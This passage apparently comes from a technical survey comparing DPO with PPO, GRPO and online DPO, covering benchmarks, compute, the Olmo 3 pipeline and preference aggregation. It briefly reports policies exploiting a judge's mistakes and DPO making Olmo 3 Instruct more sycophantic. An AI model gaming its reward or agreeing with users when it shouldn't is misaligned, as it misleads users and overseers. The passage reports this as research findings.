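That ranking also calls for caution because the benchmark used online DPO, so its result doesn't represent ordinary DPO. Each win rate came from 200 prompts, and the judge was only about 70% accurate. Still, PPO's poor result is probably what a team would get from a standard implementation and a modest search. REINFORCE, a much older and simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, did about as well as DPO when it subtracted a baseline from the reward, so the problem seems to be PPO rather than reinforcement learning in general.

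### The same data for both methods

Ivison and colleagues ran the fairest test of ordinary DPO against PPO with a learned reward model. They started from the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, and compared the two methods on five preference datasets. For each dataset, they ran DPO directly on the preference pairs. For PPO, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, then ran PPO with the same prompts. On 11 benchmarks, the PPO models scored higher for all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points, a statistically significant difference.

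The average conceals larger differences between skills. Subtracting DPO's scores from PPO's for each dataset gives:

| Dataset | Coding | Safety | Truthfulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | +4.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | +0.5 | +12.1 | −2.7 | +1.2 |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | +1.7 | −0.6 | −2.0 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | +6.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.8 | −0.1 | +2.2 | +1.2 |
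| Average | +2.9 | +2.3 | −2.5 | +0.7 |

PPO's advantage in safety comes almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena dataset, which was collected on a site where volunteers compare chatbots. These volunteers seem to prefer more toxic answers, and training on their choices lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, PPO was on average very slightly less safe than DPO. PPO therefore seems to limit the damage from bad data rather than produce safer models in general.

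The coding result is more consistent, since PPO led on all five datasets. Part of the lead again comes from DPO sometimes making the model worse. The starting model scored 45.1, and DPO lowered this on three of the datasets, to 39.0 in the worst case, while PPO never scored below 45.6. DPO beat PPO on truthfulness with every dataset except UltraFeedback, which produced the best models for both methods.

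PPO also benefits from larger reward models and from prompts without preference labels, neither of which DPO can use directly. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the overall average from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of the gain came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. When Ivison and colleagues took the prompts from GSM8K's training questions, accuracy reached 62%, compared with 46% for the starting model.

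These extra resources didn't always help. In a second set of experiments with Llama 3 8B, DPO averaged 64.1 and PPO with the large reward model averaged 65.8. Adding more mathematics and coding prompts reduced PPO's average to 58.9, which was lower than the model's average before any preference training.

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes another test on UltraFeedback, made while developing a later series of models. The starting model averaged 55.7, and neither DPO (55.2) nor the two PPO runs (54.5 and 55.5) improved on it. Length-normalised DPO, which divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens, had the best score, 57.3, but it scored as low as 46.8 across the six settings the developers tried. That range of more than 10 points is much larger than the 0.3-point difference between DPO and the best PPO run. The developers chose length-normalised DPO partly because it was simpler and faster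 than PPO.

### Comparisons with GRPO

Since 2025, researchers have more often compared DPO with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) than with PPO. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with their average. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes that this avoids the extra computation and instability of PPO's value network. Because of this difference, if GRPO outperforms DPO, that is evidence for reinforcement learning but not necessarily for PPO.

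Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with ordinary DPO, online DPO and GRPO. They gave all three methods the same source of feedback, an answer checker in mathematics and an existing reward model in chat. On Math500, a set of competition problems, ordinary DPO raised accuracy from 47.4% to 53.7%, GRPO to 58.1% and online DPO to 58.7%. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge, the win rates were 39.4% for ordinary DPO, 59.1% for GRPO and 62.8% for online DPO. GRPO therefore outperformed ordinary DPO but had no advantage over online DPO, which also trains on fresh answers. They tested only one starting model.

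Smaller studies point in both directions. Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025), in *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained four Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K and tested them on 200 questions:

| Model size | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.5% | 25.0% |
| 3 billion | 16.5% | 5.5% |
| 7 billion | 43.5% | 72.0% |
| 14 billion | 74.0% | 75.5% |

At 14 billion parameters, GRPO and DPO differ in accuracy by three questions. GRPO's written reasoning scored considerably higher at that size, both when a larger model judged it and on an automatic test of whether it supported the reference explanation. But Mohammadi and colleagues used the same settings at every size, and suggest they suited the 3-billion-parameter model badly. GRPO also received separate rewards for correct answers and for format, while DPO had only preference pairs.

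*StatLLaMA* (2026) describes a statistics assistant whose developers switched from GRPO to DPO after disappointing results. From the same starting model, three GRPO runs scored between 54.0% and 57.2% on GSM8K, and DPO scored 57.9%. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a success rate of 21% with a planner trained by DPO and 18% with one trained by GRPO. Both differences are small, and comparing the algorithms was not the main aim of either project.

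### Twenty versions of DPO

Researchers can also change DPO's loss when it performs badly, and dozens of papers propose ways to do so. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) tested 20 versions, including the original, with the same code and data. Li used each version to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K five times, with different random seeds.

The original DPO averaged 49.8%. ORPO, which combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one loss, scored highest at 53.9%, followed by DPO-Positive (DPOP) at 53.6%. No version was significantly better than the original after a correction for the number of versions tested.

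Li's test was too small to support the conclusion that changing the loss is worth only about one percentage point. Given the variation between seeds, a version would have needed to beat DPO by roughly six points for the test to detect a difference, so leads of about four points, like those of ORPO and DPOP, could be real. Both methods put extra weight on keeping the chosen answer likely, which should help if displacement hurts DPO in mathematics. Li also found a bug that fed the data to the model in the same order for every seed. Five main methods kept their ranking when Li reran them with the bug fixed. Before the fix, however, 12 of the 20 versions had identical final losses for every seed, so their five runs may not be independent.

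Only SimPO, which drops the reference model and compares the average log-probability per token, differed significantly, and it did worse, scoring 38.2%. The settings probably explain much of this. Li used β = 0.1 and three passes through the data, and *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) had warned that SimPO collapses with a β this small and three passes. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) found that SimPO with β between 2 and 10 averaged 62.4, against 63.4 for DPO. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2025) found that DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO perform similarly at their best settings but differ much more at other settings.

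Li's study also compared DPO with a version of GRPO. At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K, ahead of supervised fine-tuning at 54.4% and DPO at 49.1%. On MATH, a harder benchmark of competition mathematics, GRPO and DPO scored nearly the same, at 26.6% and 26.5%.

The ranking changed at 7 billion parameters. SimPO went from last place to first with 85.8%, followed by DPO with 83.9%. Supervised fine-tuning scored 76.4%, barely above the untrained model's 75.8%. Li didn't run any online method at this size, so the study can't show whether GRPO would have kept its lead.

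SimPO's first place also depended on how Li scored the answers. The main score counts an answer only if it is in the expected format. A more lenient score, which looks for the right number anywhere in the answer, gives DPO 85.0% and SimPO 81.0%, with two other versions of DPO between them. Supervised fine-tuning comes last on both scores, so its fall to last place is a more reliable finding than SimPO's rise to first.

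### Why the results disagree

The sharpest disagreement is between two tests of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K. Li found GRPO nine points ahead of DPO, while Mohammadi and colleagues found it more than six points behind. At 7 billion parameters, Mohammadi and colleagues' DPO model scored 43.5%, whereas Li's model scored 75.8% before training. The prompts and numerical precision differed, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that training settings or answer formats can affect scores more than the choice of algorithm does.

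Once the tuning is reasonable, the source of the feedback seems to matter most:

| Comparison | Reward for reinforcement learning | Answers in DPO's pairs | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, summaries | Learned reward model | Fixed, from a similar model | DPO |
| Ivison and colleagues | Learned reward model | Fixed, from public datasets | PPO, slightly |
| Xu and colleagues, CodeContests | Program tests | Fixed, from the dataset | PPO, by far |
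| Li, 1.5 billion parameters | Correct answers | Fixed, from the model itself | GRPO |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, mathematics | Answer checker | Fresh, from the current model | About equal |

Reinforcement learning outperformed DPO most clearly when its reward came from checking the answer and DPO was trained on a fixed set of preference pairs. A program test is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so PPO can optimise against it for longer before the score stops reflecting the quality of the answers.

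DPO's results also depend on whether its dataset covers the kind of text the model would write. The pairs in the 2023 summarisation experiment did, because they came from a model much like the one that DPO trained. The CodeContests pairs came from outside the model. PPO doesn't depend on this coverage in the same way, because it trains on whatever the current policy writes.

Model size has a less consistent effect. Xu and colleagues found that PPO's benefit in programming grew with size, and Mohammadi and colleagues found that GRPO outperformed DPO only at 7 billion parameters. Both patterns fit the idea that reinforcement learning needs a model that already solves some problems, since it has nothing to reinforce when every answer in a group is wrong. None of these comparisons used a model with more than 34 billion parameters, so they are poor evidence about the largest models in use today.

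Finally, the way outputs are judged can change the size of a lead, or even which method leads. GPT-4's choice between DPO and PPO summaries changed with its prompt, and in Li's comparison, the method that won at 7 billion parameters depended on the marking rule. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiment, ordinary DPO had an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 53.2% when one version of GPT-4 was the judge and 39.4% when another was. Both judges ranked the methods in the same order, so comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies.

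### What each method costs

DPO saves the time that PPO and GRPO spend generating answers, but estimates of the saving vary widely. Li used 0.33 GPU-hours to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 2.8 with GRPO, about eight times as many. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO took four minutes on one GPU, while GRPO took three hours on two and gave a slightly worse model. *TUR-DPO* (2026) reports a much smaller difference, with DPO taking 48 GPU-hours and PPO 67 to reach a 65% win rate on Anthropic's dialogue data. Because both methods were measured to the same win rate, the comparison takes into account any faster improvement by PPO. However, the paper proposes a rival method, and its carbon estimates for DPO and PPO are twice what its own formula gives, so its compute figures need some caution.

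DPO also takes a lot of compute for large models. The final *Tulu 3* run took 10 hours on 8 H100 GPUs (80 GPU-hours) for the 8-billion-parameter model, and 19 hours on 64 GPUs (about 1,200 GPU-hours) for the 70-billion-parameter model. These figures exclude the compute used to find good settings. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), which studied how the best settings change with model size, used about 11,800 H100-hours, including nearly 3,400 for evaluation. Most teams would search far less, but the wide range of scores in *Tulu 3* shows the risk of not searching.

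DPO is simpler to engineer because training doesn't have to be coordinated with a system that generates and scores answers. Online DPO loses this advantage. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and at least 8 more for generating answers, whichever online algorithm they ran. Online DPO still uses less memory than GRPO because each training step needs only two answers per prompt rather than a whole group. However, DPO runs often diverged suddenly until the researchers adjusted the optimiser.

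A team with a limited budget may gain more from better preference data than from PPO. When Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train models on 14 datasets, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, a difference of 9.5 points. PPO's average lead over DPO was 0.7 points. The best dataset was UltraFeedback, whose labels combined separate ratings for several aspects of each answer.

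## Does DPO need fresh samples, and where is it used today?

DPO can improve a model without fresh samples, but training on the model's own recent answers usually improves it more, as Lanchantin and colleagues found in mathematics and chat. Researchers disagree about the reason. One explanation is that a fixed dataset can't show which answers the policy currently makes likely. Another is that models learn to judge answers more easily than they learn to write them, and ordinary DPO has no separate judge. Developers often use DPO first and reinforcement learning afterwards.

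### What a fixed dataset can't measure

The KL penalty in two-stage RLHF is an average over the policy's own answers, so estimating it requires samples from the current policy, as Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data*. Answers from the reference model can only be used to estimate the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which gives little weight to answers the reference model rarely writes.

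In the earlier example of likelihood displacement, policies A and B have the same DPO loss, although B gives 89% of its probability to answers outside the preference pair. A's KL divergence from the reference model is 0.36 nats, and B's is 1.15 nats. PPO would quickly penalise B because about nine in ten of B's samples would be answers outside the pair, but DPO draws no samples.

Song and colleagues analyse the problem in terms of coverage, or how well the answers in a dataset represent those a policy might produce. They assume that the data come from the reference model, and measure coverage by the largest value of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Global coverage means that this ratio stays below some constant for every policy. Local coverage requires this only of policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model. They prove that DPO needs global coverage to be sure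 of finding the best policy, while local coverage is enough for online reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

Suppose the reference model gives a bad answer a probability of $10^{-40}$. Global coverage must include a policy that always gives that answer, so its constant must be at least $10^{40}$. A policy whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most 1 nat can give the answer a probability of only about 1%, but that is still about $10^{38}$ times the reference model's probability. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee good performance by itself, and their result for online methods also assumes that this ratio is reasonably small.

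Xu and colleagues' counterexample relied on a preference with no noise, but Song and colleagues show that DPO can fail even when the true rewards are bounded, and that its policy can have an infinite KL divergence from the reference model. An infinite divergence requires the policy to give an answer that the reference model never gives, so for a real language model the risk is a very large divergence.

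Their remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on the labelled pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from the policy's own samples. These samples need no labels, so HyPO doesn't need a reward model. It outperformed DPO on general chat benchmarks and on Reddit summaries, where it had a higher win rate and a smaller KL divergence.

According to the same analysis, a fall in the likelihood of both answers in a pair can be desirable. If a dataset contains only mediocre answers, a good policy should shift probability from them to better ones. DPO can do this when the network generalises correctly from the differences between the answers it has seen.

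### Why a reward model can help

In online DPO, the labels for new answers often come from a reward model trained on the same preference pairs that ordinary DPO uses. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask how this extra step can help. By the data processing inequality from information theory, a reward model can lose information about human preferences but can't add any. Sampling can't add any either, since no person judges the new answers. They also prove that training through a reward model and training directly on the pairs lead to the same policy under ideal conditions if the reward model and the policy can represent the same functions, much as Shi and colleagues found.

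To see whether the routes differ in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They used the DPO loss throughout, so differences between DPO and PPO as optimisers couldn't affect the results. The reward model started from the same SFT model as the policy and learned from the same preference pairs. For online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became the new pair.

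Online DPO's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher than ordinary DPO's, with GPT-4o as the judge. The gap stayed roughly the same with smaller fractions of the data. A round of online DPO also improved a model that had already gone through ordinary DPO, and it helped more than a second pass of ordinary DPO did.

Several existing explanations don't fully account for this gap. Swamy and colleagues agree that poor control of the KL divergence contributes. But both versions used the same DPO loss with the same kind of penalty, and adding a KL penalty on fresh samples, as HyPO does, doesn't completely close the gap to online methods. Another possible explanation is that extra samples make the optimisation easier, even if they contain no new information. More samples should then help further, but nearly tripling the training set with new prompts barely changed the win rate.

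Reward models might also make better use of varied data than policies do. Swamy and colleagues tested this with a narrower dataset, in which the SFT model had written all the summaries and GPT-4o had chosen the winners. A round of online DPO still improved the model trained with ordinary DPO. However, when both methods started from the SFT model, they did about equally well. This suggests that part of the original gap arose because the answers in the human-labelled dataset came from various other models. The experiment can't show how large that part is, because it also replaced the human labels with labels from GPT-4o, which judged the final summaries too.

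Another explanation is that explicit reward models generalise better than implicit ones to unfamiliar answers, as Razin and colleagues found with paraphrases. Swamy and colleagues found that explicit models were already more accurate on held-out pairs from the original dataset. The more accurate models were also better at picking the best of many new summaries. The explicit models' advantage on new answers may therefore come from learning the original task better, but this doesn't explain why they learned it better.

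Swamy and colleagues propose that the cause is a generation–verification gap, meaning that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one. In a maze, a good route is any that reaches the exit without crossing a wall, and a model can learn this rule from examples of successful routes. But to find a route from any position, it must learn the best direction at every point.

Neural networks often need fewer examples to learn a simple function than a complicated one, even when they are large enough to represent both. A reward model may therefore learn a fairly simple rule that fits the labels. The second stage then searches only among policies that are optimal for such rules, while ordinary DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the labels through more complicated rules. Shi and colleagues' sparse rewards are a precise example.

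Summarisation seems to have such a gap. When Swamy and colleagues used a reward model much smaller than the policy, it picked good summaries almost as well as one of the same size. They also predicted that online DPO would lose its advantage on tasks where judging was about as hard as writing, and tested two:

- **Two-word summaries.** With so few words to choose, writing a summary takes little more than scoring the options. Online DPO improved the win rate by about one point at most.
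- **Matching a human summary.** They replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one written by a person. Judging by this standard requires knowing the human summary, and a model that knew it could simply copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement, although a second pass of ordinary DPO brought a small one, so there was still room to improve.

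Both results match the prediction, but the ROUGE-L result has another possible explanation. The reward model had no access to the human summaries, so it may have ranked the new summaries too inaccurately to help, however hard or easy they were to write. All these experiments also use one kind of task and fairly small models. The hypothesis is plausible for mathematics and programming, where checking a solution is often much easier than finding one, but the paper doesn't test it there.

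### Online and iterative DPO

Online and iterative DPO use the same loss as the original method and replace the dataset as training goes on:

```
policy = SFT model, or a model already trained with DPO

repeat:
    reference = frozen copy of the current policy
    for each prompt in the next set:
        answers  = several samples from the policy
        scores   = ratings from a reward model or another judge
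        chosen   = answer with the highest score
        rejected = answer with the lowest score
    train the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss
```

In iterative DPO, each set contains thousands of prompts and there may be only two or three rounds, while online DPO generates new pairs every few training steps. Swamy and colleagues always used the model that wrote the answers as the reference model, as in this loop, but other versions keep the original SFT model. Replacing the reference model each round allows more total change, because the penalty starts from zero again.

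DPO's preference pairs can come from measured success rates instead of a reward model's scores. In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning*, a language model writes plans for an agent in a simulated world. The agent follows each plan many times, and plans with higher and lower success rates become the chosen and rejected answers for a round of DPO. The improved planner then re-ranks the plans for the next round.

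These versions lose much of DPO's simplicity, and the policy can again learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Picking the highest-scoring of 25 answers makes this more likely, because it favours answers that the judge overrates. These versions still avoid PPO's value network and its token-by-token advantage estimates.

| Method | Fresh answers during training | Reward model or other judge | Value network |
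|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | Not needed | None |
| HyPO | For the KL penalty only | Not needed | None |
| Iterative DPO | Once per round | Needed | None |
| Online DPO | Every few steps | Needed | None |
| GRPO | A group for each prompt | Needed | None |
| PPO | Every batch | Needed | Yes |

### How GRPO resembles DPO

In GRPO, the policy writes a group of $G$ answers to each prompt, and each answer's advantage is

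$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The algorithm then uses these advantages in PPO's clipped objective, giving every token in an answer the same advantage. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, and two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

With rewards of 0 and 1, and ignoring clipping, the gradient for one group simplifies to

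$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\Big(\overline{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}-\overline{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}\Big)$$

where $p$ is the fraction of correct answers, and the bars denote averages over the correct answers $y^+$ and the wrong answers $y^-$. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) includes a proof that this is a weighted average over pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. DPO's gradient has the same form, with chosen and rejected answers in place of correct and wrong ones, but it weights the pairs differently.

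Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *It Takes Two* that GRPO works because of this contrast between good and bad answers. Developers usually choose large groups to estimate the advantages accurately, but the paper argues that a larger group only makes the estimate of the contrast less noisy. In its tests, groups of two, which are effectively preference pairs, kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16 with an eighth of the sampled answers and 21% of the training time.

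Small groups are less useful on hard problems. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of two contains both a correct and a wrong answer only 9.5% of the time, compared with 56% for a group of 16. When all the answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) illustrates this with a hard question on which all eight attempts fail, and proposes giving such questions more attempts.

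GRPO and DPO are still different algorithms. In GRPO, the difference between two answers' advantages depends on the other answers in the group, whereas the weight of a pair in DPO doesn't depend on what else the model wrote. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) gives an example of two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6. Their advantages in GRPO differ by 2.0 if they are the only members of the group, but by about 0.9 if the group also includes two answers with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2.

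DPO and GRPO also stop learning from a preference in different ways. DPO gives a pair less weight as its margin grows. In GRPO with groups of two, a correct and a wrong answer always have advantages of +1 and −1, but such pairs become rare once the model almost always answers correctly. They become rare only because GRPO draws fresh samples, which makes it closer to online DPO than to the original DPO. This similarity may help explain why Lanchantin and colleagues found little difference between GRPO and online DPO.

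### DPO in current training pipelines

*Olmo 3*, a technical report by Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), gives an unusually detailed account of how developers now use DPO. It describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, which the Allen Institute for AI released along with the data and intermediate versions from every stage. After pretraining, the institute used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which programs check the answers where possible. Its earlier Tülu 3 models went through the same three stages.

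The last stage used a modified GRPO that discards groups in which every answer has the same reward. It also has no KL penalty, and Ettinger and colleagues report that removing it didn't cause over-optimisation. Automatic checks may have made the penalty unnecessary, although a language model judged some of the chat answers.

The DPO data for Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before answering, involved no human comparisons. For each of 200,000 prompts, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model wrote the chosen answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter version wrote the rejected one. The developers assumed that the larger model's answer was better, as *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* had proposed. Further supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone lowered the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the complete pairs raised it to 72.9.

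The policy wrote none of these answers, so DPO can help without fresh samples. But Ettinger and colleagues found that stopping early was important, and they adjusted the size of the dataset accordingly.

They also tested DPO and RLVR separately and together on the 7-billion-parameter Think model. The average score was 70.1 after supervised fine-tuning alone, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with RLVR added, and 74.1 with both. The gains are small and each figure comes from a single run, but they suggest that neither stage makes the other redundant. The DPO model was also more likely to solve a problem from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, at least once in up to 32 attempts, so reinforcement learning has correct answers to reward on more problems.

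Olmo 3 Instruct answers without the long reasoning. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), its DPO data consisted of three parts: 125,000 pairs from a strong and a weak model, 125,000 pairs chosen by GPT-4.1 from the answers of 23 models, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. Scores for the 32-billion-parameter version, Olmo 3.1 Instruct, show how much changed at each stage:

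| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 (harder mathematics) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO produced the whole improvement in chat, and reinforcement learning then reversed about a third of it. Reinforcement learning contributed most on the harder mathematics problems. The stages ran in a fixed order, so the table doesn't show what reinforcement learning would have achieved without DPO.

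DPO also made the 7-billion-parameter model more sycophantic, which these benchmarks don't measure. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the model's rate of agreeing with the user when it shouldn't more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning. Training only on the pairs from a strong and a weak model led to more sycophancy than training only on the pairs chosen by GPT-4.1.

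The DPO stage took less time than reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, a full search over DPO learning rates took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per run, although unstable hardware stretched the work over several days. The first reinforcement learning runs took about five days, and the developers later continued the best one for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. Reinforcement learning used about five times as much hardware time for generating answers as for training, because the answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens.

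Olmo 3's order of stages is common but not universal. In *WildTrace*, a study of whether outsiders can detect a model's training data, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) describe supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical sequence. They repeated it on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with about 2.15 million example answers, 260,000 preference pairs and 170,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. But Ettinger and colleagues note that most recent recipes for reasoning models had left out preference tuning, though SmolLM3 was an exception.

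Outsiders know much less about closed models. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers train on large amounts of undisclosed data after pretraining. The best detection method Zhang's team tested did little better than chance. Swamy and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1 as a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning on its own samples, but that doesn't show whether a DPO stage came first. Without the preference data and the scores from each stage, outsiders can't measure how much DPO contributes to these models.

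## What does a single better-or-worse label leave out when quality has several aspects?

Many datasets record only which of two answers a labeller preferred overall, whereas UltraFeedback rates each aspect separately. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, object that overall preference pairs "only indicate which response is generally better". The label doesn't show, for example, that one summary was more concise and the other more informative. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, make the same criticism of DPO. They argue that a binary label discards the strength of the preference and the trade-off behind it, and that this limitation is structural.

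A pair in which each answer wins on a different aspect is called a preference conflict. The criticism combines four claims about such pairs, and some are stronger than others:

- The label doesn't record which aspect decided the choice.
- Pooling the labels fixes a trade-off that nobody chose.
- Conflicting pairs pull training in opposite directions.
- Some preferences don't fit any single score.

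Suppose two answers have the following scores for accuracy and brevity, and two judges weight these aspects differently:

| | Accuracy | Brevity | Total for judge 1 (weights 0.7 and 0.3) | Total for judge 2 (weights 0.4 and 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 1 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Answer B | 3 | 4 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

Judge 1 prefers A by 0.5 points, and judge 2 prefers B by 1.0 point. They agree on how accurate and how brief each answer is, and disagree only on how much each aspect matters.

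### The missing reason

When a labeller picks A, the dataset records the choice but not the reason. If the labeller adds up weighted scores without mistakes, the choice shows only that they gave accuracy a weight above 0.6. A labeller who cares only about accuracy, one who almost chose B, and one who simply likes long answers would all give the same label. DPO makes the whole of A more likely relative to B, so training on this pair favours A's length as well as its accuracy. Only other pairs can separate the two.

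*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. The best reply might list possible illnesses, recommend a doctor or offer reassurance, depending on how a labeller ranks accuracy, referral to experts and reducing anxiety. Written guidelines rarely specify how to trade off principles such as avoiding harm against one another in borderline cases. According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), labellers therefore have to decide which principle takes priority, and the ordering they use may not be in the official list.

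Buyl and colleagues also found many labels that their list of principles couldn't explain. They had GPT-4o judge the answers in two safety datasets against 21 principles, one at a time. When at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it, human labellers still chose the other answer 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. The labellers may have made mistakes or cared about something outside the list, or GPT-4o may have misjudged the answers, but we can't tell which from the labels alone.

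### A trade-off that nobody chose

Suppose the two judges label equal numbers of comparisons between A and B, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Judge 1 picks A 62.2% of the time and judge 2 picks it 26.9% of the time, so A wins 44.6% of the pooled comparisons. The reward gap that fits this rate is −0.22, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.56 for accuracy, a weight neither judge uses.

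The pooled gap also differs from the average of the judges' gaps, which is −0.25. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) explain that averaging the judges' probabilities differs from averaging their rewards because the sigmoid compresses large gaps. They also prove that a mixture of Bradley–Terry judges doesn't generally follow a Bradley–Terry model.

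The trade-off also depends on who does the labelling. If judge 1 supplied three quarters of the labels, A would win 53.4% of the comparisons and have the higher score. A developer could cause this reversal by hiring different contractors, without deciding how much accuracy should matter.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers collect several labels for a pair and keep only the majority's choice. If the two judges each gave half of a large enough set of labels, the majority would almost certainly favour B. Keeping only that choice would discard the 44.6% of labels that favoured A, and B would seem to win every time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed that DPO's best-fitting gap for such a pair is infinite.

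### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as information that affects the labels but isn't available to the model that learns from them. In the example, the hidden context is which judge made the choice. It could also be which aspect a single judge happened to focus on that day. In Anthropic's preference data, labellers judged helpfulness in one part and harmlessness in the other. If a developer merges the two parts, the standard applied to each pair also becomes hidden context.

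Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting one score per answer to better-or-worse labels ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give every answer any score.

Borda count rewards broad acceptability more than strong support. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with three equally large groups that read summaries:

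| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but DPO ranks them first because they win 50.3% of comparisons against each of the other two lengths. Their lead is only about 0.01 points, so in practice DPO would score all three lengths almost equally, even though two of the groups have strong preferences.

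Whether this is a fault depends on the case. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Training on these users' choices removes information that matters greatly to a minority. But they also warn that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The Borda ranking also depends on which answers the developers chose to compare. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, the top answer changes when a third answer's share of the sampled alternatives rises from 2% to 4%. With rewards estimated from Pew opinion surveys, changing how often each option appeared in the comparisons could alter the ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions, and the top choice for 136. They calculated these rankings directly, without training a language model, but the result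 suggests that the problem isn't limited to invented numbers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking still matches the ranking by average reward if hidden context adds independent random variation with the same distribution to every answer's reward. A labeller's passing moods might roughly meet this condition, but it fails when some answers are much more divisive than others, as with the short and long summaries.

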